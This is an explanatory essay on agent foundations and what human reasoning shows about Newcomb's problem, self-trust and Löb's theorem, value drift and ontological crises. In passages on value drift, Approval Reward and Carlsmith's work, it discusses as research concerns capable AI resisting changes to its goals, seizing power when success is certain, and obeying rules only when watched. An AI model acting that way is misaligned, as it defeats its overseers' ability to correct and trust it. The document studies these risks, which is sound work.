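# What human beings show about the problems of agent foundations

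## The four problems and why human beings are a test case

Agent foundations is the study of how an ideal agent should reason, decide, trust itself and keep its goals while being part of the world it acts in. An agent here is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, so a person is an agent and a robot may be one. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out an early programme for the field at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI safety.

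Most of the field's puzzles come from the last part of that definition. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the open problems, explains why with a video game. The player is outside the game, pressing buttons and seeing pictures, and never has to think about themselves as an object on the screen. A real agent is part of the world it is trying to change. It is smaller than that world and cannot hold a complete model of it. The world may also contain copies of the agent, or someone who can predict it. And the agent is made of parts that can change, including its goals.

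Human beings are in this position too, and they are far from ideal, so people who disagree about how much the puzzles matter keep bringing up humans.

### Expected utility, and what people do instead

The usual model of an ideal agent is the expected-utility maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value under one fixed scale of values. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, gives the example of a person choosing between £100 for certain and a ticket with a 20% chance of £1,000 and an 80% chance of nothing. The ticket is worth £200 on average. But suppose that £100 has a value, or "utility", of 1 for this person and £1,000 has a utility of only 4, because the first hundred pounds matters more to her than the ones after it. The ticket's expected utility is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so she takes the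 £100. Her caution is consistent with the theory, which allows her any utilities as long as she uses the same ones in every choice.

Why should anyone's preferences fit such a scale? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that they will if they meet a few conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* lists. One is that preferences form a consistent order. Another, independence, is that a preference between two options does not flip when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third thing. A common defence of the conditions is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and end up three pence poorer, holding what she started with. (If she sees the whole scheme coming she can escape this version,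 but the textbook has another that catches her anyway.)

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that break the independence condition. In the dollar version that later experimenters used, they are:

| | Option | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | $1 million for certain |
| | B | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | C | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
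| | D | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take A in the first choice and D in the second. No expected-utility maximizer can strictly prefer both, whatever utilities it assigns to the money. If u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of one and five million, and the utility of nothing is zero, then preferring A to B means that u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1). Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5). Preferring D to C means the reverse, 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1).

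Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found this pattern in 17 of 29 people in 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), which adds that researchers no longer generally regard expected utility as an accurate description of how people choose. But the result depends heavily on the set-up. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022), Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko pooled 81 experiments and called the pattern "a fragile empirical finding". It appears mostly when the sums are huge and hypothetical. The working version of their paper lists one researcher's experiment with hypothetical millions, in which 43.6% of 236 people chose A and D and 6.8% made the opposite mistake, choosing B and C. In the same researcher's pilot with small real prizes, about 90% of 49 people chose consistently.

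This fragility is to some extent good news for the theory. But choosing B and C violates expected utility just as much as choosing A and D does, and in one experiment on the same list, with real prizes of at most about $23, 56% of 155 people chose B and C.

People may also choose somewhat at random, and that noise can look like a pattern. This worry has been most acute for Allais's other example, the common-ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure payment to a gamble but switch to the gamble when the experimenter shrinks both chances of winning by the same factor. In 2024, Christina McGranaghan and colleagues showed that random error could produce this switch even in expected-utility maximizers, and they found no systematic effect when they asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by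 Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, responded with a stricter test, which counts a departure from expected utility only when more than half of the choices go one way in the first problem and more than half go the other way in the second. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% still showed the effect and 7% showed its reverse. In the 2024 study's data, which covered a wider range of gambles, both figures were 10%. Other departures look more robust. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's classic questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced the original results for 94% of items.

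A defender of the theory can reply that choosing A and D can maximize expected utility after all, if regret counts as part of the outcome. Somebody who takes D and wins nothing has little to regret, since that was the likely result anyway, but somebody who takes B and wins nothing has passed up a certain million and may regret it for years. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes this reply seriously, and it is a fair one, but it does not explain plainer failures. Offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds, an ideal maximizer would say 181 and 457. Almost nobody can, although the answer follows from arithmetic that everyone accepts. People also forget things and overlook options that they would have preferred.

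People are better described as heuristic agents, which decide by habits, rules of thumb, emotions and partial plans and have no single fixed scale of values. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued for studying this kind of rationality, one that fits the information and computing power living creatures actually have.

### The four problems

**Newcomb's problem.** The physicist William Newcomb devised this puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A person faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box. She may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. If it predicted that she would take only the closed box, it put $1 million in that box. Otherwise it left the closed box empty.

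| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that the money is already in place, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. A friend who could see inside would advise taking both in either case. The argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. At 95% reliability, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the expected payoff at $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. An accuracy barely above one half would be enough to favour one-boxing. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but upgrading doesn't make anyone rich. On their view, the predictor rewards irrational people, and the most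 a rational person can do is become disposed to one-box before the prediction is made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a way of reconciling the two sides, though they still disagree about whether one-boxing is itself rational. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, PhilPeople's *Survey Results* put support for one-boxing at 31%.

*An introduction to Newcomblike problems* extends the puzzle beyond mind-readers to any case in which another agent knows something, even imperfectly, about how the chooser decides. One example is two accused partners who think alike. Each gets 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 8 years. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the partner does. Yet a prisoner who is 80% sure that the partner will make the same choice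 should expect 4 years after confessing and 2.4 after staying silent.

**Self-trust.** Any agent that acts over time leaves part of the work to a later self, who will know more and may see things differently. Self-trust is an agent's justified reliance on what that later self will believe and do. A student who puts off an essay until Friday is relying on their later self to remember the plan, still think it a good one, and sit down to write. *Embedded Agency* treats this as a special case of delegation to a successor, in which the earlier agent decides what the successor will be like and then leaves all later decisions to that more intelligent successor. Self-trust is hardest for a reasoner that relies on formal proof, because such a reasoner cannot in general prove that its own proofs, or those of an equally strong successor, are sound. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle.

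**Value drift** is change over time in what an agent ultimately wants, whether or not the agent approves of the change. A goal-directed agent has a reason to prevent most of it, even if it has no fondness for its present character. For example, a woman who wants above all to protect a forest might be offered a job that would, in ten years, make her want it cleared. She has to judge the offer by what she wants today, and by that standard it is worse if she later wants the forest cleared. So she turns the job down, unless the salary would let her save more trees than her later self would cut down. Soares and Fallenstein expect the same logic in very capable machines, because most of the goals such machines could have would give them an incentive to resist attempts to change their behaviour. Drift is not in itself irrational, though. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people change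 their minds, and the conditions behind expected utility apply only to preferences held at one time.

An agent faces an **ontological crisis** when its model of the world changes and the new model no longer contains the terms in which its goals are stated. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a system meant to produce as much diamond as possible, with "diamond" defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system comes to model the world with quantum physics, it has to identify atoms in a description that does not list them, and its original goal doesn't specify how. The human example on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work appears, is a religious believer who loses faith in God. Aims that came from the old view can become obsolete or even meaningless, and the person has to rebuild their preferences to fit the new view.

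### The dissolution claim

Some researchers think we should stop idealizing agents as utility maximizers. The dissolution claim is that the problems of agent foundations come from this idealization and vanish for heuristic agents. It has some appeal for each of the four problems. In Newcomb's problem, two ways of calculating expected utility give different answers, but most people use neither. The Löbian obstacle arises for a reasoner that wants a proof of its own soundness, and people get through life without one. An agent with no fixed scale of values has nothing definite to protect from drift, and vague goals may survive a change in the agent's picture of the world that would undermine a precise goal. Soares and Fallenstein assume the opposite, describing their subject as problems that face "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system".

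The claim is harder to assess than it looks, for two reasons. First, the line between maximizers and heuristic agents is blurry. Expected-utility theory concerns which act an agent chooses, not how the agent arrives at it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that habits and rules of thumb may be efficient ways of maximizing, since working out the best option takes time and effort. Somebody who brushes her teeth every morning without thinking about it may be doing just what a perfect calculator would recommend. People fall outside the theory because they are inconsistent and bad at arithmetic, not simply because they use heuristics. Second, some of the problems arise even for agents that don't maximize. Both arguments about the boxes apply to anyone who prefers more money to less, and a person with no theory of choice still has to take one box or two.

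Human beings can be read as evidence for both sides. People are not expected-utility maximizers, yet others predict them, they break their own resolutions, their values shift, and some lose their faith. On one reading, this proves that the four problems arise for every agent. But people also build cities and raise children without having solved any of the problems, and on the opposite reading, this proves that agents can manage without solutions. These facts are compatible, and the two sides disagree about what follows from them.

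### What to ask of the human evidence

To get further than trading examples, it helps to put the same three questions to each problem.

- Does it arise for people at all? For Newcomb's problem, that means someone really has learned how a person decides, and the payoff really depends on it.
- Does it cost them anything? The comparison should be with what they would have got by deciding differently, judged by what they themselves want.
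- How do they cope? They might have a general solution, a method that would also work in cases nobody has met before. They might have a local workaround, such as a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalizes their own later choices (giving the car keys to a friend before the first drink, for instance). Or their environment might shield them, so that the hard version never turns up. Nobody has yet had their brain scanned overnight by a demon with a million dollars to give away.

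"People get by" answers the question of how much people lose to these problems, and only roughly. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem gets by too, going home quite pleased with her $1,000. Only someone who knows what the one-boxers took home can see that she lost anything.

This does not answer the question of how human beings cope with the problems, which matters most to anyone who wants to draw lessons about other agents. A general solution could carry over to other agents. A workaround carries over only if they have the same means available, and protection that comes from the surroundings need not carry over to an agent in different surroundings. For example, human beings do not run into exact copies of themselves, but a computer program can, and anyone who has its code may be able to run it in advance to see what it does.

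*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. Suppose the agent knows itself well enough to know that it will take the $5. Then the statement "I take the $10" is false, and in formal logic anything follows from a falsehood, including that taking the $10 would bring the agent nothing. Some simple proof-based agents do reason this way and take the $5. People easily take the $10, which is good evidence that this mistake is avoidable. But watching them do it does not show anyone how to build another agent that would, so how real-world agents avoid the mistake is still an open question in the survey.

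People who cite human beings as proof that the problems are universal also need to show that the problems are serious when they arise. A man who loses his faith has been through an ontological crisis, but if a year later he still loves his children, does his job and gives to the same charities, the crisis may not have been much of a problem.

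## How each side argues from the human case

Most people who argue about what human beings show about agent foundations work on AI safety. Their disagreement usually starts from a broader one about whether intelligence has a simple theory.

### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018 the researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to a way of thinking that he saw behind agent foundations and did not share. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, which physicists can describe with an equation and prove things about. Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness, an idea that biologists need all the time but cannot write down in the same way. To work out how fit an animal is from its traits, they would have to describe its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. A realist will find it natural to look for the one ideal theory of decision,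 and will think contradictory preferences very bad even when nobody can see how they would lead to harm.

Ngo thought that intelligence was more like fitness. Taken together with his later replies to critics, his argument was roughly this:

1. Intelligence in people and animals is messy, and so is intelligence in artificial neural networks.
2. Messy things rarely have a simple theory, and an idea without one often stops making sense at the extreme. "Fitter" means something, for example, but "perfectly fit" does not.
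3. So a theory of perfectly rational agents will probably not tell us much about real ones.

Ngo's claim is weaker than the dissolution claim. He said only that studying ideal agents is a poor way to learn about real agents, not that people have no trouble with predictors or with lost faith. He also mentioned, as evidence against his view, that people think well about many things that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that there is something general for a theory to describe. He answered that animals can thrive in new habitats too, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a simple formula.

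The essay grew out of a conversation about morality. A friend had told Ngo that accepting a contradiction in one's moral views was like accepting the false claim that 51 is prime. Ngo thought morality was more like taste in food, where you might want your tastes to be consistent but ignore that wish when the tastes are strong enough. The friend replied that such a contradiction would wreck the thinking of an agent with a far larger brain. Ngo answered that a much smarter agent might be just as oddly put together as a person. Evidence about human beings can't settle this disagreement, because both of them were talking about minds smarter than any human.

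Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, accepted most of the comparison with fitness but denied that it mattered. He argued that the theory of evolution is worth having even though no biologist can write down the fitness of a given animal, and that the great variety of animals is a reason to want it. He also said that the field inherited the idea of perfect rationality from decision theory and is trying to adapt it to agents with limited computing power. Ngo doubted that the field should start from perfect rationality. He also doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by thinking about organisms that live forever and have endless children, and suspected that looking at real animals had contributed more to the discovery.

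Another reply disputed the second premise. Nobody expects a simple formula for the coastline of Africa, but fairly simple physics determines which coastlines are possible. On this view a human brain is like one coastline, and its messiness is no evidence against a theory of minds in general. The reply is good, but if people are one arbitrary example among all possible minds, their problems may be peculiar to them too. The same critic made a second point that seems stronger. Someone with two conflicting intuitions still has to choose what to do, and that choice settles the conflict in practice.

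Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had a more practical worry. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* breaks it into three premises: an imprecise theory can't be used to build things two or more levels above it, working AI systems are at least that far above any theory of ideal agents, and such a theory will always be imprecise. A programmer who writes "x + y" can ignore the underlying circuits because the addition practically always works. Few ideas outside mathematics and physics are that dependable. If Shah is right, the theory might be true of people but still of little use to engineers.

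Defenders of the field also use human beings more directly:

1. The four problems come from an agent's situation as part of the world it acts in.
2. People are in this situation, and they do not maximize expected utility.
3. So the problems do not come from maximizing, and other agents in the same situation should expect them too.

Nate Soares has argued in this spirit that people face Newcomb-like problems all the time, and Wei Dai has argued that they go through ontological crises. The argument works for any problem that people really have, so its defenders need to show, one problem at a time, that people have it. It works least well for the Löbian obstacle, because people do not rely on formal proof.

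Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, and finds it hard to think of relevant experiments. An anonymous critic replied that human beings and current AI models are both good test subjects, and asked why a theory that applies to neither should be expected to apply to the first really powerful AI, which will probably be just as messy. Altair answered that the aim is a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about present systems, but that after a little over three years of work there was not yet a theory to test. The critic's demand seems a fair standard for the field, provided it doesn't require people to behave like ideal agents. The theory would only need to predict where people behave like ideal agents and where they don't.

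Ngo has largely changed sides. In an earlier exchange, a reader had pointed out that astronomers were right to look for simple orbits, even though they wrongly expected circles. Ngo replied that planets were a convenient example, and that people who study what makes us happy could spend a long time writing elegant equations to no purpose. In the discussion under Altair's post, he wrote that he now basically endorses something very close to realism about rationality, and that researchers should treat sociology much more like physics.

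### People who like diamonds

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope drew a more hopeful lesson from human beings. Both work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. Their main example was the diamond-making machine that Soares and Fallenstein also discuss. Researchers have tried to describe this machine as a program with unlimited computing power. Some attempts start from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and picks the best action in light of them all, or from AIXI-tl, a version with limits on time and program length.

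Turner, who wrote the essay and credited Pope with the approach, complained that researchers had jumped to AIXI with very little evidence that it was the place to look. It was as if a man told a friend that he had lost his phone, and the friend suggested an exact latitude and longitude. The phone might be there, but why look there first? And all the while there were people walking around who liked diamonds. The argument has a simple form:

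1. Some people care about particular things in the world, such as diamonds, dogs or their own families.
2. Everything that exists has a cause, so some real process makes people care about these things.
3. That process has almost nothing in common with AIXI.
4. So researchers should study how people do it before they invent solutions for ideal agents.

Turner imagined an alien who says its people dealt with the alignment problem by training computers made of protein, a few of which ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten how the method worked and can't promise that it works above human intelligence, but it leaves behind a few billion of the computers for inspection. These computers are human beings. Turner thinks that many researchers should then make it their top priority to find out how the aliens got so far.

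When people manage something that is hard according to the theory, it may be easy, it may be hard but possible, or people may never have had to do the hard version. Turner and Pope's first two premises are difficult to deny, and they establish that a physical agent can care about real things without being anything like AIXI. They don't establish that this is easy or, as the alien admits, that the same process would work in a more capable agent. Turner later added a note saying that there may be good reasons to study AIXI-style agents, and that the complaint was about jumping to them without giving any.

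One reader who liked the essay wrote that theories of intelligent agents often prompt the question "are humans expressible in your framework?", and that the answer often seems to be no. Such theories seem unable to describe agents that are as capable as people and get along as well, even though people deceive each other far less than they could. This is a useful test, but a theory that fails it may either be wrong about agents in general or leave out something that people have and other agents could lack.

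Another reader objected that human values are not particularly stable and only look that way because humans are so limited. If people could change themselves as they liked and become much more intelligent, the reader argued, not much of their present values would survive. Turner asked in reply whether somebody choosing among value-changing pills, who understood what each one did, would really pick one that left their new values almost unrelated to the old. The reader granted that the objection was badly put and offered the example of contraception. People used to want sex and children, which looked like a bundle, but once they could have sex without children, many did. The reader said most people today would agree that those people kept their true values, but a survey taken before contraception would have produced very mixed answers. The reader suspected that we look at whichever values survived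 and call them our true values afterwards.

Turner did not accept that this was a case of changed values, and thought the two desires had probably come from different kinds of past experience. That may well be so, but if people had two separate desires all along, nobody could have confidently inferred this from their behaviour before a new technology revealed it. So the stability of people's values under present conditions is weak evidence that those values would stay stable if people had much greater powers.

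A sceptical reader also objected to the diamond example, claiming to know nobody who values diamonds for their chemical structure. People want a scarce status symbol, partly because diamond sellers have told them to. Defenders of the essay replied that dogs or family members would do just as well as examples, and they are right. But the complaint does point to a difference between people and the diamond machine. A woman who loves her dog never has to say which arrangements of atoms count as the dog, but the machine has to say which ones count as diamond. It is supposed to fill the universe with diamond, so it would repeat a small mistake in the definition everywhere.

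One reader raised the same kind of doubt about kindness, arguing that people treat each other well partly because they have roughly similar amounts of power, and pointing to how we treat animals. Defenders cited loving parents and vegans. One of them also calculated that picking the kindest person out of 1,000 takes only about ten yes-or-no choices' worth of selection, since ten halvings narrow 1,024 people to one. If so little selection makes such a visible difference, the defender argued, there must be plenty of room to go further. I think this shows less than it seems to, because the variation, though large, lies within the human range, and all 1,000 candidates grew up among others who could retaliate.

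### Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, partly agrees with both sides. He expects powerful future AI to be ruthless, meaning it will do whatever best achieves its goals and will gather power along the way. But he grants that the simple models of agent foundations fail to describe people, and he is not satisfied by the usual excuses, such as people not being smart or reflective enough to behave like the models. He attributes this failure to a part of human motivation that he calls Approval Reward.

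The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to get more of the results that a reward signal marks as good and fewer of those it marks as bad. Byrnes thinks the brain has a similar signal. It marks pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, and it responds to dozens of other things, including how other people seem to feel. Suppose a man cooks dinner for a friend and they are paying attention to each other. He feels good if she seems to enjoy herself and bad if she winces, so he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing. The signal then spreads to similar situations, including ones where he only imagines what she would think, so he feels a little proud when he scrubs the pan properly at midnight, alone. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day in most people.

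This signal is unusual because it responds to thoughts as well as visible behaviour. Byrnes argues that if a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed it following the rules, the robot would learn to want her to notice it following them, rather than to take pride in following them. It would have no objection to breaking them behind her back. The man at the sink can't evade the signal this way, because it depends on what he himself thinks he is doing.

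This also gives Byrnes an account of where wishes about one's own wishes come from. Wanting something can have effects by three routes:

- The agent acts on the want and gets the thing.
- Somebody else detects the want and reacts to it.
- The agent's own reward signal detects the want and reacts to it.

For a utility maximizer, the first route is normally the only one that matters. If it is good to get X, then it is good to want X, because wanting X helps to get it. So the agent's wishes about its wishes simply line up with what it wants anyway. In people, Byrnes thinks, they come mostly from the third route. By and large, we want to have the desires that the people we admire would think well of if they could see inside our heads. This is how somebody can crave sweets and wish they didn't, or hate homework and wish they liked it. (The second route is the one that Newcomb's predictor uses.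 Byrnes sets it aside, though he suspects that it plays a small part in human life, since most people are bad at hiding their intentions.)

If this is right, it explains why the woman who turns down a job to protect her future love of forests sounds slightly inhuman. Approval Reward gives people no particular reason to hold on to their present desires. If the people she admires are impressed by those who grow and change, she will want to grow and change too. Byrnes thinks people accept a change only if it looks good by the standards they have at the time, so they accept education but not brainwashing. He also mentions two forces that work against change. First, what people admire in themselves influences whom they look up to, and vice versa, and this loop can mildly lock in their values. Second, wanting to impress a real person next year is an ordinary goal about the future, so people have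 the ordinary reason to hold on to it.

The theory also applies to self-trust. An 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years has never been a doctor, so past rewards for being one can't explain why she goes to chemistry class. Byrnes claims that somebody saving up for a car, who seems to be suffering now for the sake of a later self, is mostly enjoying it already, because he feels proud and tells his friends how well it is going. On this account, people carry out long plans partly because they get some of the reward in advance. People should therefore find it hard to stick to a plan that nobody admires. Byrnes's example is "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. Outsiders used to assume that anyone who said they were doing this was lying, and the practice became more common once there was a community that admired it. This fits the account, but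 it also fits the simpler idea that people copy their friends.

Most of the evidence for Byrnes's theory is that it matches a lot of everyday experience. The brain circuit behind it is a hypothesis about small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, and Byrnes says nobody has pinned down the details. An obvious check would be to look at sociopaths, whom he basically explains as people with very weak Approval Reward. They ought to guard their goals more closely and need less admiration to follow a long plan, and he says they are a bit more like this in certain ways. But when a reader asked how sociopaths come to have wishes about their own wishes, he replied that he didn't know, and that a podcast on related matters had left him unsure what to think. In May 2026 he added that the podcast now made a great deal of sense on his theory. That is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a prediction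 made beforehand.

Another reader reported replacing the imagined judge in their head with a fictional character of their choosing. They said they began to feel proud of selfish acts, and that the deaths of people they loved have hardly affected them since. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's description of their own mind. But if it is accurate, people can tamper with their own Approval Reward, and an AI able to edit itself might do so more easily.

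Byrnes draws different conclusions for different kinds of AI:

| Kind of AI | Would it have Approval Reward? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | To some extent | They learn largely by imitating people, who have it |
| Agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning | Not unless programmers put it in | Nearly all existing reward signals respond only to outward behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one that works like the human one |
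| Utility maximizers | No | Under the usual assumptions, there is no way to fit it into the theory |

It is unclear whether language models' human-like behaviour would last as the models became more powerful. Pessimists think it is fake or brittle. Byrnes took no side, because in December 2025 he did not believe that language models would ever lead to AI with general human abilities. He also had strong doubts about whether Approval Reward would work in the designs he did expect, because a machine would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among other people.

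This gives only limited support to the dissolution claim. Byrnes agrees that people largely escape the pressure to preserve their goals, but on his account they escape it because of Approval Reward, and being a heuristic agent would not be enough. An agent that ran on habits and rules of thumb, but had strong wishes about the future and no Approval Reward, would have the same reason as a maximizer to protect those wishes. His theory also doesn't resolve the problem of the two boxes, and he says that AI without Approval Reward might still have ontological crises.

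### Rules, power and company

There may be other ways to escape the pressure. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith replies to the argument that AI systems made with current methods will have strange, inhuman drives that lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic at the time, agrees that the drives may be strange, but argues that strangeness is most dangerous in an agent that pushes very hard for long-term results. An agent can also have motives that concern its own actions, as many people do. For example, someone with a strict rule against lying rejects any action that would be a lie.

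Such a person is an awkward case for the theory. Suppose that refusing to tell one lie today will lead her to tell five next week. She would lie today if she wanted to minimize the number of lies she tells, but she refuses. Carlsmith points out that her preferences can still be consistent at every moment. To describe her as a maximizer, we would need a utility function that counts only lies told now, and we would have to replace it with a new one a moment later. The conditions behind expected utility allow this. Her rule also gives her no special reason to make sure she still has it next year. She is therefore a second kind of agent that can tolerate value drift, and she doesn't need Approval Reward to do so.

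Carlsmith grants that consistency over time might bring some advantage, but doubts that it is large. Charisma and energy seem to matter far more to success than immunity to bets that guarantee a loss, and a person who wants to win more often would do better to go to the gym or take a public speaking class. This is surely true of people, because they mostly compete with others who are also inconsistent and have better things to do than look for contradictions to exploit. An agent surrounded by experts at exploiting contradictions might gain more from consistency than from charisma or energy.

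The harder problem for rules is that an AI has to follow them while pursuing a goal. An AI told to make as much money as possible without breaking the law has a reason to look for actions that are legal but nearly as bad as the illegal ones. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, and thinks that relying on strange minds smarter than us to turn down power would be extremely dangerous. People who follow rules also look for loopholes, in tax law for example, but they can only search so far.

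People also have fewer options than a very powerful agent would. Carlsmith observes that human beings do not share exactly the same values and will resist being killed or brainwashed, but are not at present trying to wipe each other out. This shows that agents can live together without being perfectly obedient or perfectly good, but not what they would do with overwhelming power. In Carlsmith's analysis, whether an agent tries to seize power depends on how much it wants the power, how content it is with the alternatives, how much it dislikes the necessary methods, and how much it fears failing. A person who would quite like to rule the world may not try because they would probably fail, but an agent with the same ambition that was sure to succeed would not have that reason to hold back.

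People also rarely have to be good on their own. Byrnes argues that institutions work mainly because most people, he guesses about 99%, want to follow norms for their own sake and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. The other 1% still do damage, but he thinks honest police officers, judges and tax inspectors have a chance of keeping them in check. As evidence, he points to nation-building, where outsiders have given good constitutions to corrupt, low-trust societies without making them work like Switzerland. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, likewise describe AI agents as "unconstrained by the social norms and institutional structures" that surround people. So when a person copes well with a hard problem, it may be partly because of the people around them, and an agent that copied only the person would lack that support.

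## Formal results and whether they reach human reasoners

A theorem applies only to agents that meet its assumptions, so this section covers the three most important formal results that people argue about and which of their assumptions human beings meet. Löb's theorem creates the problem of self-trust for machines that rely on proof. The money-pump argument is supposed to show that capable agents must maximize expected utility. The third is a theorem about what simple learning machines can settle on when others predict them.

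### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A formal system is a list of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. T can express facts about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of symbols and a number can encode any such string. Prov(P) is the arithmetical statement that T proves P.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves "if Prov(P), then P", then T proves P itself. Proving "if Prov(P), then P" for every statement P would amount to a proof, inside T, that T's proofs are reliable. By Löb's result, T can prove it only for statements that T can prove anyway.

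The proof uses a self-referring sentence L, built so that L is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then P". It goes like this:

1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves "if Prov(L), then P", since that is what L amounts to.
2. T can check its own proofs, so if it proves L, it also proves Prov(L).
3. From these two facts T can derive P. So Prov(L) implies Prov(P), and T can prove this implication.
4. By assumption, T proves "if Prov(P), then P". So T proves "if Prov(L), then P".
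5. But that is L again, so T proves L.
6. T therefore proves Prov(L) as well, and with step 4 it proves P.

If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that T cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, unless it does prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied the theorem to machines that build other machines. They wanted an agent that would approve of building a very similar agent with similar goals, which would approve of building another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it is considering switching on a successor that follows the same rule with the same T.

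1. The agent can't go through the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will know things that the agent doesn't, and may be cleverer. It needs a general argument.
2. It can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves that action safe.
3. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it needs "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take.
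4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T can already prove safe directly.
5. So the general argument fails, and the agent turns down the successor, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself.

The agent could approve a successor that relied on a weaker system, if T proves that the weaker system is sound. But that successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

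*Working through a small tiling result* gives an example in which a program will be asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a certain other program as its successor. The programmer wants every program in the line of succession to take the chocolate. A program is called good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program that could ever succeed it. The obvious design takes the chocolate and accepts any successor that it can prove, in a formal theory T, to be good. But a program built this way can't accept a copy of itself. To prove the copy good, it would have to prove that any program with a proof of goodness in T really is good, including a program that refuses chocolate. Since the program that refuses chocolate is not good, the first program would have to prove that T contains no proof that it is. That would be a proof in T of T's own consistency, which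 is impossible.

A small change to the definition avoids this problem. A program now counts as good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. The copy is written to accept only provably good successors, so the proof is trivial and the program accepts its copy. But the program still has no general trust in its own proofs. It rejects a harmless successor that searches for a proof that a proof exists, and the essay concedes that the change is brittle and specific to this problem.

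Nor does it help to let the agent trust its successors without any argument. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows, in a model based on formal logic, that careless ways of doing this let an agent put off an important task for ever. Suppose the task is to press a button, and any day will do. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will make sure the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it now. Tomorrow's agent reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. (Owners of gym memberships may recognize the pattern.)

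Human beings don't meet the assumptions that create the obstacle. A person's beliefs are not a consistent list of axioms, and hardly anybody waits for a proof before acting. Löb's theorem limits what a mathematician can prove inside a formal system, but she can still believe that the system is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff recognized this and remarked that the existence of human beings shows which demands on an intelligent agent are too strong. If intelligent people fail to meet a requirement, it isn't necessary for intelligence. But an agent that rewrites itself may need more than intelligence, and later that year several researchers argued about how much more.

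### The argument about human self-trust

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote online that theoretical research was inefficient and that the institute's quick progress was a sign of this. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student working on machine learning, disagreed. In his experience, somebody had already explored almost every promising idea he came up with. He thought the institute found new results easily because it had misunderstood how its research related to other people's, and his main example was the Löbian obstacle.

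Steinhardt gave two reasons for doubting that the obstacle mattered. First, people seem perfectly capable of predicting their own behaviour, and he had yet to see an argument that AI would be different. Second, computer scientists routinely prove facts about what programs will do, although no method can do this for every program.

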